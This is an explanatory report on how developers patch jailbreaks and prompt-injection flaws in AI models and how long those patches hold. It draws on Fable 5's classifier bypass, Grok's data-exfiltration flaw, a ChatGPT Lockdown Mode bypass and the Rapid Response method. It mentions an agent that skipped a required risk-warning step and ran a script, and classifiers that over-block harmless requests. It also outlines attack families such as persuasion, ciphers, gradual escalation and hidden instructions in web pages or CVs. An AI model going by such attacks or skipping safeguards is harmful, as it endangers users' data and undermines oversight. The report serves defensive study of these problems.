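# How long AI safety patches last against adaptive adversaries

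## What is a safety patch, and what counts as its failure?

A safety patch is a change that a developer makes to an AI model's safeguards in response to a known attack. The models here are large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. People can use some of these models' abilities to cause harm, so developers add safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. When people find a way past the safeguards, developers patch them, and attackers look for another way. How long a patch lasts depends partly on what counts as a failure.

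### Safeguards and the attacks on them

A bakery that runs a customer chatbot might want to keep its lemon cake recipe secret. One option is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline, for instance by showing it many requests for the recipe paired with polite refusals. Another is a safety classifier, a separate model that screens messages and blocks those that look like the recipe or an attempt to get it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. One classifier reads the user's message, and a second scores the answer as the model writes it. The system cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold.

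A jailbreak is an input that makes the model reveal the recipe anyway. A customer might ask for a short story in which a retired baker remembers making the cake, step by step. If the same framing also produces the bread recipe, the supplier list and the staff wages, it is a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be. Sharma and colleagues require the method to get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions within one domain, such as chemical weapons. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, applies the term to methods that work on many different requests, even in unrelated domains.

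Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because a complicated harmful project needs many correct answers in a row. In a deliberately simple model, Sharma and colleagues assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the attacker would get detailed answers at all of ten steps only about 0.6% of the time.

Prompt injection works through material that the model reads on a user's behalf. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may treat that line as an instruction. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection, in which an outsider works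 against the user, from jailbreaking, in which the user works against the developer.

Researchers sort attacks into families, each of which exploits a particular weakness:

- Persuasion gives the model a reason to comply, such as a claim of authority, a part to play or a hypothetical scenario.
- Encoding hides the request in a cipher or other notation and leaves the model to decode it, as *TERM* (2026), a paper on jailbreak defenses, describes.
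- Multi-turn conversation begins on an innocent topic and moves toward the forbidden one by degrees, so that, as *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) explains, each message looks harmless alone.
- Iterative search uses a second language model, which writes an attack, reads the refusal, rewrites the attack and tries again.
- Optimized strings are runs of characters, often gibberish to a human reader, that an algorithm adjusts piece by piece to make the model more likely to comply.
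- Skilled humans improvise by trial and error, and in 2025 Nasr and colleagues still found them routinely succeeding where automated methods had failed.

An attack from any family can be static, if the attacker chose it before the test and does not change it, or adaptive, if the attacker designed or revised it for the defense it faces. The work of adapting is usually called attacker effort, and researchers measure it in expert hours, queries or money.

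### Why repairing a model differs from repairing software

The word "patch" comes from software, where a repair usually removes a specific fault. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which a visitor types text into a form and the site's database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because attackers can rephrase endlessly.

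Safeguards against jailbreaks have a similar weakness. A model or classifier learns a boundary between inputs it allows and inputs it blocks, and that boundary isn't written down as a rule. Rando, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that developers often respond to a reported attack by adding a filter or training against that specific attack. This moves the boundary so that the reported attack is blocked, but close variants may still be allowed, and some harmless requests may now be blocked too. When Anthropic repaired its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

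Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured both side effects in *PatchBench*. For each open model tested, they collected 50 prompts that had drawn harmful answers and used another model to generate 19 harmful rewordings and ten harmless look-alikes of each prompt. Then they applied repairs that push a model's internal activity toward refusal while it runs. On Google's small Gemma 4B model, the bluntest method raised refusals of the harmful prompts from 18.2% to 87.1%, but it also reduced the share of harmless look-alikes that the model answered from 98.8% to 28.4%.

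A more selective method refused 87.6% of the harmful prompts and still answered 86.7% of the harmless ones, so the damage depends partly on how the repair is made. The damage is also easy to miss, as with one repair to the Llama 8B model that lowered its score by only 0.07 points on a standard knowledge test but by 26.3 points on the look-alikes. The harmful rewordings were mild, mostly paraphrases, translations and typing errors, and nobody was revising them to beat the repair. The refusal rates would probably be lower against an adaptive attacker.

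A repair can also be correct and have no effect. *SkillSecurer* (2026) covers repairs to agent skills, which are written instructions that an AI agent loads for a task. One repair added a step requiring the agent to show the user a risk warning and wait for agreement before running a script. Ordinary software would have executed that step, but the model DeepSeek V4 Flash skipped it and ran the script. Over 30 runs pairing models with skills, the repairs cut successful attacks from 13 to 3.

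Software patches can still be unreliable. Google's Project Zero team studies zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Its *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) reported that a quarter of the zero-days the team counted that year were closely related to flaws already made public. Stone (2022), also of Project Zero, found that at least nine of the 18 from the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, and that better patching and testing would have prevented at least half of the 18. In those cases, a complete repair was available but the vendors had not made it. Nobody yet knows what a complete repair would look like for a learned boundary.

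### Four ways a patch can fail

The most obvious failure is that the original attack works again. A model's answers vary from run to run, so an attack that a patch blocks nearly every time may still succeed occasionally. A developer who loosens a classifier because it annoys customers may also allow the original attack to work again.

Perhaps more often, a variant of the blocked request gets past the patch. The bakery's developer blocks the story about the retired baker, but a customer gets through by asking for a play about one. *Patcher* (2026) describes a severe case of this, in which someone has planted a secret trigger in the model during training. Correcting the one prompt that a user reported leaves the trigger working in all other prompts.

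A patch can also stop every rewording of one attack and still miss an unrelated family of attacks. Such attacks are out-of-distribution, meaning that the examples used to build the patch included nothing like them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two classes of attack that got past the first Constitutional Classifiers, which had done well in testing. One scattered the request through a longer text, and the other had the model disguise its answer. A patch's strength against one family is a poor guide to its strength against another. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports that encodings and other fixed disguises worked in 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, compared with 8.52% for iterative search.

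Finally, a later model can lose the repair. In Franco's tests, persuasion succeeded in 0.42% of attempts against Fable 5 and 7.63% against its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a different model to write the attacks in the later round, which may account for some of the gap, and the figures do not show whether any particular patch was lost. In a separate post, Stone (2022) describes a clearer case from software. Developers completely fixed a flaw in Apple's Safari browser in 2013, but a large code cleanup undid the fix in December 2016. Apple had to fix the flaw again in January 2022, after attackers had used it.

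Each of these failures also needs a threshold, because a safeguard can fail partially. Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack an early version of their classifiers by trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model's, so the safeguard held if failure means a universal jailbreak. But nine reports contained answers to more than six of the questions at that level of detail, and over 30 contained an answer to the easiest one. If a single harmful answer counts as a failure, the same safeguard failed many times. Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition, and that researchers commonly leave the judgment to another language model, which can be wrong.

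### Three durations

Suppose a researcher finds an attack on 1 March, the developer's patch takes effect on 11 March, and a reworded version of the attack gets through on 10 April. The period between discovery and repair is ten days. The lifetime of the patch is 30 days, if variants count as failures. The lifetime of the attack is how long it keeps working. Counted from discovery, that is ten days on this model and possibly far longer on other companies' models.

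The start and end of a patch's life are harder to date in practice. A repair counts only once it is deployed. Beer (2022), another Project Zero researcher, described flaws in a phone graphics chip that the chip's designer had already fixed, but phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi and others had not yet received the update. Failures can also stay hidden. The 2013 Safari repair lasted almost four years, but the flaw then stayed open for another five before its second repair, and Stone could not establish for how much of that time attackers had been using it. The date of a reported break is therefore only the latest date on which the patch can have failed.

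An old attack can still work on newer models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Xander Davies recalled breaking one model in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public. A model released six months later took the team over seven hours to break. Davies measured attacker effort, which is often more informative than calendar time because a safeguard that nobody attacks can last for years. With many safeguards to compare, one can estimate a half-life, the time or effort after which half of them have been broken. The estimate must allow for censoring, which occurs when some safeguards are still unbroken at the end of observation.

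### Counting attacks and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a safeguard works at a given moment. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that obtain the forbidden result. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. The bakery's developer might measure both by testing the chatbot with 200 attacks and 1,000 ordinary questions.

| Safeguard | Attacks that succeed | Attack success rate | Harmless requests blocked | False positive rate |
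|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 60 of 200 | 30% | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| After the patch | 6 of 200 | 3% | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| Block everything | 0 of 200 | 0% | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |

The patch has cut successful attacks by a factor of ten and multiplied false alarms by five. The 3% attack success rate also understates the risk, because it is measured per attempt and an attacker can make many. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

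A patch's lifetime means little without its false positive rate. No old attack, variant, new family or later version could get a recipe out of the chatbot in the last row, but the chatbot also couldn't tell customers the opening hours. Rando and colleagues call such a model "safe-but-useless". The early classifiers that Sharma and colleagues put through more than 3,000 hours of attack refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product. Their later version added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals, but the evidence for its strength came from automated tests, not from the paid attackers. Cunningham and colleagues got refusals down to 0.05% of traffic in a system that human attackers tested for over 1,700 hours.

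## How is a jailbreak patched, and how long does the repair take?

A developer who learns of a jailbreak has to block it without blocking much else. A careful repair goes through roughly the same steps at any company, although there is no standard procedure. How long the repair takes depends heavily on how serious the developer thinks the jailbreak is and which part of the system has to change.

### The steps of a repair

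Suppose the bakery's chatbot gives the lemon cake recipe to a customer who asks for a play about a baker, and the customer reports it. Developers need a way to receive such reports. Anthropic opened a program for jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model on HackerOne, a site where outside researchers submit security flaws, and is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Developers can also find jailbreaks in their own records, which Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives as a reason for keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days.

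The developer then tries to reproduce the attack. The chatbot's answers vary, so this takes repeated attempts, and the attack might work 2 times in 100 or 90. Trying the attack on other models also helps. If a weaker model gives the same answer without any trick, the jailbreak has gained the attacker very little. Reviewing these results helps the developer rate the jailbreak's severity and then judge how much disruption a quick repair would be worth.

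Next, developers collect variants of the attack, so that the repair covers poems about bakers as well as plays. They can write these by hand or use a language model, as the Rapid Response method does, to generate many variants from a few observed attacks. They also need harmless requests that resemble the attack, such as one for a play about a baker who falls in love, so that the safeguard doesn't learn to block everything about bakers.

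The developer can retrain the classifier with these examples. Changing its threshold is quicker because it needs no training. If the classifier scores each message from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.8, lowering the threshold to 0.6 will stop more attacks, but it will also block every harmless message that scores between 0.6 and 0.8. After either change, the developer runs the new version on a large sample of ordinary conversations and tries again if it blocks too many.

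Developers can deploy a patch quickly when the model runs on their own servers, because one update reaches every user. Deployment is much harder when anyone can download the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, because the developer can publish a repaired version but can't recall the old copies.

### Where to make the repair

A developer can patch a jailbreak in at least four places. The repair times below are rough, because developers seldom publish how long each kind of patch takes.

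| Place | Speed | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Fastest, since the developer only edits text | The model may ignore the new text or apply it too widely |
| Safety classifier | Immediate for a new threshold, longer for retraining | More false positives |
| Model weights | Usually slowest, since the developer must retrain and retest the model | Changes in unrelated behavior |
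| Software around the model | Depends on the fault | Users may lose features |

Instructions are the text that a developer places before every conversation. They are easy to change but unreliable because a model may not follow them, just as DeepSeek V4 Flash could skip the warning step that a repair had added to an agent skill.

A classifier is harder to bypass with persuasive prompts because it runs separately from the model. Shortly after Fable 5's release, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced that they had got past its restrictions. Anthropic disputed this, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said that Pliny had only persuaded the model not to refuse, that the classifiers were still running, and that the answers contained only information that was already public.

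The separation also lets a developer repair the classifier without changing the model, which makes it harder to measure how long a patch lasts. An outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, warns that its results are a snapshot, because Anthropic could retune the classifier at any time without renaming the model. Researchers therefore need to record the date of each test as well as the model.

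A repair made by changing the model's weights works even if no classifier is running. But the same weights produce everything else the model does, so the developer has to check whether the change damaged unrelated abilities.

The best place to patch prompt injection is often the software around the model. Ordinary code can stop a model from sending data to an unfamiliar address, whatever instructions the model has read. The user may then have to approve more actions or give up some features.

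### Fable 5, from release to repair

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only a small group of trusted partners received Mythos 5, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for everyone else, and its classifiers blocked dangerous security requests and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

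Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the classifiers. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to review the researchers' report. According to Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, Moussouris wrote that Fable refused to review code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code. A model has to find a flaw to fix it, so an attacker could use such a request to find flaws. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

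On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior US officials, according to media reports collected in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the directive required Anthropic to get a license before giving access to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

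Over the following two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the behavior in the report. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1.

These dates limit how long the repair could have taken but don't establish its exact length. Kahn found it unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, and Anthropic's account doesn't give the date the classifier was finished. If the researchers found the bypass after Fable's release, the repaired model returned 20 to 22 days after they found it. Talks with the government took up much of that time, so the technical work may have been considerably shorter.

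Fable was also offline for 19 of those days. Developers normally leave a model running while they repair it, so attackers can use the jailbreak for the whole repair period. Taking Fable offline limited public access to the unrepaired model to about three days, but legitimate users also lost access while it was offline.

### What the repair achieved and what it cost

The new classifier's block rate of over 99% is good evidence that the technique in Amazon's report no longer works reliably. Anthropic adds that the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, though not in enough detail to help an attacker.

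The figure is much weaker evidence about variants. Anthropic did not publish the prompts behind it, so "the specific technique" might mean Amazon's exact wording or a broad collection of rewordings. It also didn't say whether anyone had revised the attack to get around the new classifier after seeing it blocked. A real attacker would do that, and there are many ways to ask for help with faulty code.

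The repair is difficult because the harmful and harmless requests look so similar. After restoring access, Anthropic published a list of what Fable's security classifiers should and shouldn't block. It sorts requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited uses** help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid.
- **High-risk dual uses** are part of a security professional's normal work but could do great harm, such as developing exploits or finding flaws that other widely available models can't find.
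- **Low-risk dual uses** mostly help defenders, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- **Benign uses** include ordinary debugging and fixing flaws that are simple or already known.

Anthropic wants to block the top two categories and allow the last. But the same repair request could be benign for one file and high-risk for another, depending on the flaw in the code. The person asking may not know what kind of flaw it is, and the classifier may have no way to identify it either.

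Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by adding a safety margin. The classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, including many low-risk dual uses, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The day after the release, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI set off the filters by asking what protein is (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*).

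The June repair blocks more harmless coding requests than before, but Anthropic did not say how many more, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the repair justifies the extra blocking.

Moussouris had predicted this drawback before the repair, writing that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. In passages quoted by Willison (2026), in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris argued that the prompts worked because they were legitimate defensive requests, and that removing the ability to answer them would make the model worse at fixing bugs and checking the fixes. Anthropic did block the reported technique, so the prediction was too strong if it meant that no repair could work. But the increase in false positives supports the claim that a repair would weaken the model for defenders. After the redeployment, Moussouris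 complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way.

Developers can reduce the disruption that false positives cause. When Fable blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer, although from a less capable model. Developers can also use two classifiers in sequence, as Anthropic does in its newer system. A classifier that uses little compute screens every conversation and sends anything suspicious to a more accurate one. The first can raise many false alarms because the second checks them before the user sees a refusal.

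A developer can also make a classifier more precise after deploying it. Anthropic did this with Fable's biology classifier, which now blocks far fewer harmless questions than it did at launch. After each such change, the developer needs to test the classifier against old attacks again.

### The dispute over severity

The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the bypass was an emergency. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Nolan that Anthropic had only 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

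The directive cited the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services, according to Mayer Brown. An administration official told the news site Axios that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. Unnamed sources also said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Nobody has published the evidence for this, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it.

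Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. It defines a minor jailbreak as one that gets only into the safety margin, well short of a universal jailbreak or even a narrow harmful one, which unlocks one specific dangerous behavior. When the company gave the tasks from Amazon's report to other models, several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration.

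These tests are strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests and had an interest in the result. Anthropic also lists exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable should block, so at least one output seems to have gone beyond the safety margin, even if it was harmless in practice.

The government may also have worried less about those particular outputs than about what a slightly different request could produce. If rewording one refused request got an answer, another rewording might have exposed the abilities that only Mythos has. Anthropic found no sign of this in the reported technique, and said on June 30 that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

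Most outside security experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. About 100 signed an open letter asking for an end to the controls, arguing that other models could do similar work and that defenders needed the best tools. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found them "extraordinarily strong".

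CNAS was more cautious. While the models were still offline, it described the severity as contested and noted reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported weaknesses other than the Amazon bypass, saying that 11 older jailbreaks worked on Fable's first day.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

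The dispute was hard to resolve partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

Anthropic bases the level on four axes:

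- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 goes to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses them.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
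- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that took specialists months to find or that a trusted reporter has kept secret may score zero.

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional severity level. Reviewers can't lower it, but they can raise it, for example if the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model and will take a long time to patch. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

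Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool that a huge number of Java programs used. Its public disclosure in December 2021 set off a worldwide rush to repair servers. If someone had jailbroken an AI model at that time and used it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe, because it would have given an attacker something new and extremely dangerous. The same jailbreak would be rated zero today, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it, so the attacker would gain nothing.

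A jailbreak can become harmless without anyone repairing it, once ordinary tools can do what it unlocks. A patch that blocks access to an ability may therefore only need to last until then. A developer with limited staff could reasonably leave some old jailbreaks open and work on newer ones.

Under this rule, however, when one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, the capability gain from jailbreaking other companies' models falls, so those jailbreaks count as less severe. Each company could then cite the others' models as a reason not to repair its own, even though the total risk to the public might be rising.

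The scale also might not have settled the June dispute. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass gave attackers almost no capability gain, which would put it at or near CJS-0. Officials who believed that it exposed abilities unique to Mythos would have scored it much higher. With a shared scale, both sides would at least have seen that they disagreed about whether those abilities were unique, and that they could test this by giving the same tasks to other models.

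CNAS proposed a different set of axes four days before the government lifted the controls. Three of them, universality, unlocks and diffusion, correspond fairly closely to breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single message, through a longer conversation or while the model carries out a long task on its own. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for this, although a jailbreak that survives a long task is probably more useful to an attacker. CNAS also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to run the assessment, so that the model's developer would not be the only judge.

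### Grok and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

The White House was paying attention to Fable's repair. Without that pressure, progress on a report can be slow, as a case involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows. The security company Adversa AI found that hidden instructions on a web page could make Grok send a user's chat history to an attacker if the user just asked for a summary of the page.

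*Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack that Adversa AI reported to xAI on June 3, 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a repair, and did not respond to further messages on August 4 and 10. The attack still worked on August 19, and Adversa AI published its findings the next day without the working details. Ars Technica also found that Grok was still leaking data when it published *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026).

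The flaw therefore stayed open for at least 77 days after the report. The true figure could be much longer, because the observations ended before a fix was recorded. Adversa AI had a commercial reason to publicize the problem, since it sells software that it says can stop such attacks. But Ars Technica's account supports the central claim.

Adversa AI used a related technique to get forbidden answers from Google's Gemini. It didn't report this to Google, whose disclosure program excludes jailbreaks, but the technique still became much less successful between June and August. Adversa AI could not tell whether Google had updated its filters, changed the model or done both. An attack can stop working without a deliberate patch, so it is risky to infer repair times from outside tests alone.

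The other case is ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that OpenAI introduced for business customers in February 2026 and began extending to personal accounts on June 4, according to its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. The setting turns off or limits features that connect ChatGPT to the outside world, including live web access and file downloads. OpenAI says it is meant to stop prompt injections from sending the user's data to an attacker, but doesn't keep the injections out of the material ChatGPT reads.

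The security company Check Point found a way to get data out of ChatGPT despite its Lockdown Mode, through a flaw in the feature for previewing web pages. Duggan (2026), in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*, reports that OpenAI told Check Point on September 18 that it had removed the permissions the attack relied on. Check Point retried the attack, and it no longer worked. OpenAI made the change on its own servers, so users didn't have to install anything.

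The repair time is unknown because published accounts do not give the date of Check Point's first report. The preview feature dates from February, so the flaw can't have been open for much more than seven months. Check Point waited until November 5 to publish, 48 days after the repair, so news coverage makes the repair look later than it was.

This repair was closer to an ordinary software patch than Fable's was, because OpenAI could remove a specific permission instead of teaching a classifier to tell good requests from bad ones. But the same feature had other faults. A week before Check Point's disclosure, the security company Parameter Labs described a way to take over a user's account through a shared ChatGPT link. Check Point told The Hacker News that this was a separate flaw in the same component (*Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*,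 2026).

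## Does a patch stop attacks it was not trained on?

Anthropic published a figure for how well its patch to Fable 5 blocked the technique in Amazon's report, but none for other techniques. Attackers have little reason to repeat a blocked attack word for word, so how long a patch lasts depends heavily on what else it blocks. In published tests, patches have usually stopped the same attack when it was used for a new request, and the best ones have stopped most close variants. Patches have been much less effective against different kinds of attack.

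### Three tests of generalization

Suppose the bakery's developer trains a classifier to block the story about the retired baker. The easiest test of this patch applies the same attack to new requests, such as using the story to ask for the bread recipe. A harder test uses variants of the attack, such as a play instead of a story, or a story request full of spelling mistakes. The hardest test uses another family of attacks, such as a request written in a cipher with no fiction.

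Researchers use "unseen" and "out-of-distribution" for more than one of these tests, so a reader has to check what the training examples contained. If the attacks in both the training examples and the test feature a retired baker, for example, a classifier could pass the test on new requests by learning only to recognize retired bakers.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes two common explanations for why safety training misses new attacks. The first, competing objectives, is that a model learns both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attack can make the two conflict. The second, mismatched generalization, is that safety training covers a much narrower range of text than initial training, which includes foreign languages and odd encodings. The model may therefore understand a request in a form it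 never learned to refuse. A patch built from one attack adds that attack's form to the safety training but may leave the model vulnerable to others.

### Rapid Response

In *Rapid Response* (November 2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues introduced the main method for making patches broader. They observed that attackers had publicly broken even strong new defenses within hours of their release. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole class of attack after seeing a few examples, rather than rely on a defense that resists everything.

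In this method, the developer first observes one or more successful attacks. A language model then summarizes the strategy behind each one and writes many similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this step proliferation. Finally, the developer updates the defense using the generated attacks and harmless messages. In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 70B made 1,000 attempts to write new attacks for each strategy.

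Peng and colleagues compared five ways to use the results. All five work on the user's message, before the main model answers it.

| Method | How it works | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Trains the safety classifier further on the generated attacks | Best overall, including on variants |
| Regex | Blocks messages that match text patterns written by a language model | Strong on known attacks, much weaker on variants |
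| Embedding | Turns each message into a list of numbers and sorts the lists with a simple statistical classifier | Also lost much of its strength on variants |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the classifier the five most similar known attacks before it judges a message | Held up better on variants than regex or embedding |
| Defense prompt | Adds a reminder about safety to the user's message | Sometimes better on variants than on known attacks, but gained little from extra examples |

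Testing only new requests can make a patch look more effective than it is. After one example of each strategy, the regex patterns had cut the success of known attacks more than 15-fold. But the patterns depend on particular wording, which a variant can change.

Guard fine-tuning did far better. With one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new requests and 93.6% on variants, averaged over GPT-4o and two small open models.

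A large reduction can still leave a high attack success rate if the rate was high to begin with. Peng and colleagues plot separate success rates for known attacks and variants, but give a number only for the two sets combined. After guard fine-tuning with the full number of generated attacks, about 1.3% of the combined set still succeeded. The two sets covered equal numbers of harmful requests, so the rate on variants alone was probably no higher than about 2.6%.

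Most of that strength came from proliferation, which uses a model to write extra attacks for training. When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier on the observed attacks alone, 12% of attacks succeeded. Writing more of the extra attacks helped more than using a more capable model to write them, though the most capable model reduced the success rate by about 40% compared with the least capable.

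The language model did not always copy attacks faithfully. Once, when it was supposed to write a request for bomb-making instructions, it wrote a request for instructions on building an emergency warning device from household items. A classifier trained to block such messages could also block harmless requests.

Peng and colleagues measured false positives on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. All five methods made the system refuse more of these harmless messages. Guard fine-tuning added very few refusals, partly because the researchers set its threshold to keep refusals at their old level and partly, they suspect, because the classifier got used to WildChat's style. The test was also fairly easy. The conversations had already passed filters for inappropriate content, so they probably included few of the harmless look-alikes that were wrongly refused most often in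 *PatchBench*.

### How different were the variants?

Peng and colleagues call their variants out-of-distribution, but the classifier had seen an example of every strategy in the test. The benchmark has six strategies, and the variants changed each of them only partly:

- PAIR, an iterative search, also misspelled or translated some words.
- ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside a document for the model to complete, used a different kind of document.
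- Skeleton Key, which asks for a warning in place of a refusal, made one additional demand.
- Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, used more examples.
- Crescendo, a multi-turn conversation, also encoded the user's messages.
- The cipher attack used a different code.

Crescendo probably changed the most, because its variant combined two attack families, gradual conversations and encoded requests. However, the training examples had included each of these separately.

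The benchmark therefore tests new requests and variants, but not new families of attack. The researchers could have tested those by training the classifier on five strategies and attacking it with the sixth, but in the published experiments the training always includes every strategy that worked on a given model. The variants were also fixed in advance, so no attacker revised them after seeing what the new classifier blocked. The 15-fold reduction is good evidence that a patch can survive modest rewording, but it doesn't show whether a patch would stop a different attack invented later.

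The method also can't help until somebody notices the attack. The benchmark assumes that a developer can identify harmful answers after the model has sent them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too late if a single answer can do great damage.

### Rapid Response at Anthropic

Anthropic adopted the method in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections to keep it from helping with biological weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company ranks new jailbreaks by severity and aims to strengthen its classifiers against them within days or weeks. Anthropic wrote that proliferation also works on out-of-distribution jailbreaks, but "to a lesser degree".

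Anthropic had tested the method on real attacks. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an experiment with about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an early version of its classifiers. Anthropic split the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. The share of attacks in the later half that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%.

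This is a more realistic test than the benchmark, because a developer always has to use past attacks to prepare for future ones. But the attackers in both halves took part in the same program and pursued the same few forbidden questions, so many of them probably kept using the same tricks. Anthropic does not report how many of the later attacks belonged to families missing from the earlier half. The later attackers were also trying to beat the old classifier and never had a chance to adjust to the new one.

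Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, evaluating it took another one or two hours, and deploying it could add days. Training was therefore a small part of the repair time, at least for attacks that could be stopped by adding training examples. For attacks that expose a more basic weakness, Anthropic expected to need new kinds of defenses, which could take weeks or months.

The patch also raised the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier had become more likely to flag biology in general. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless biology would reduce the problem.

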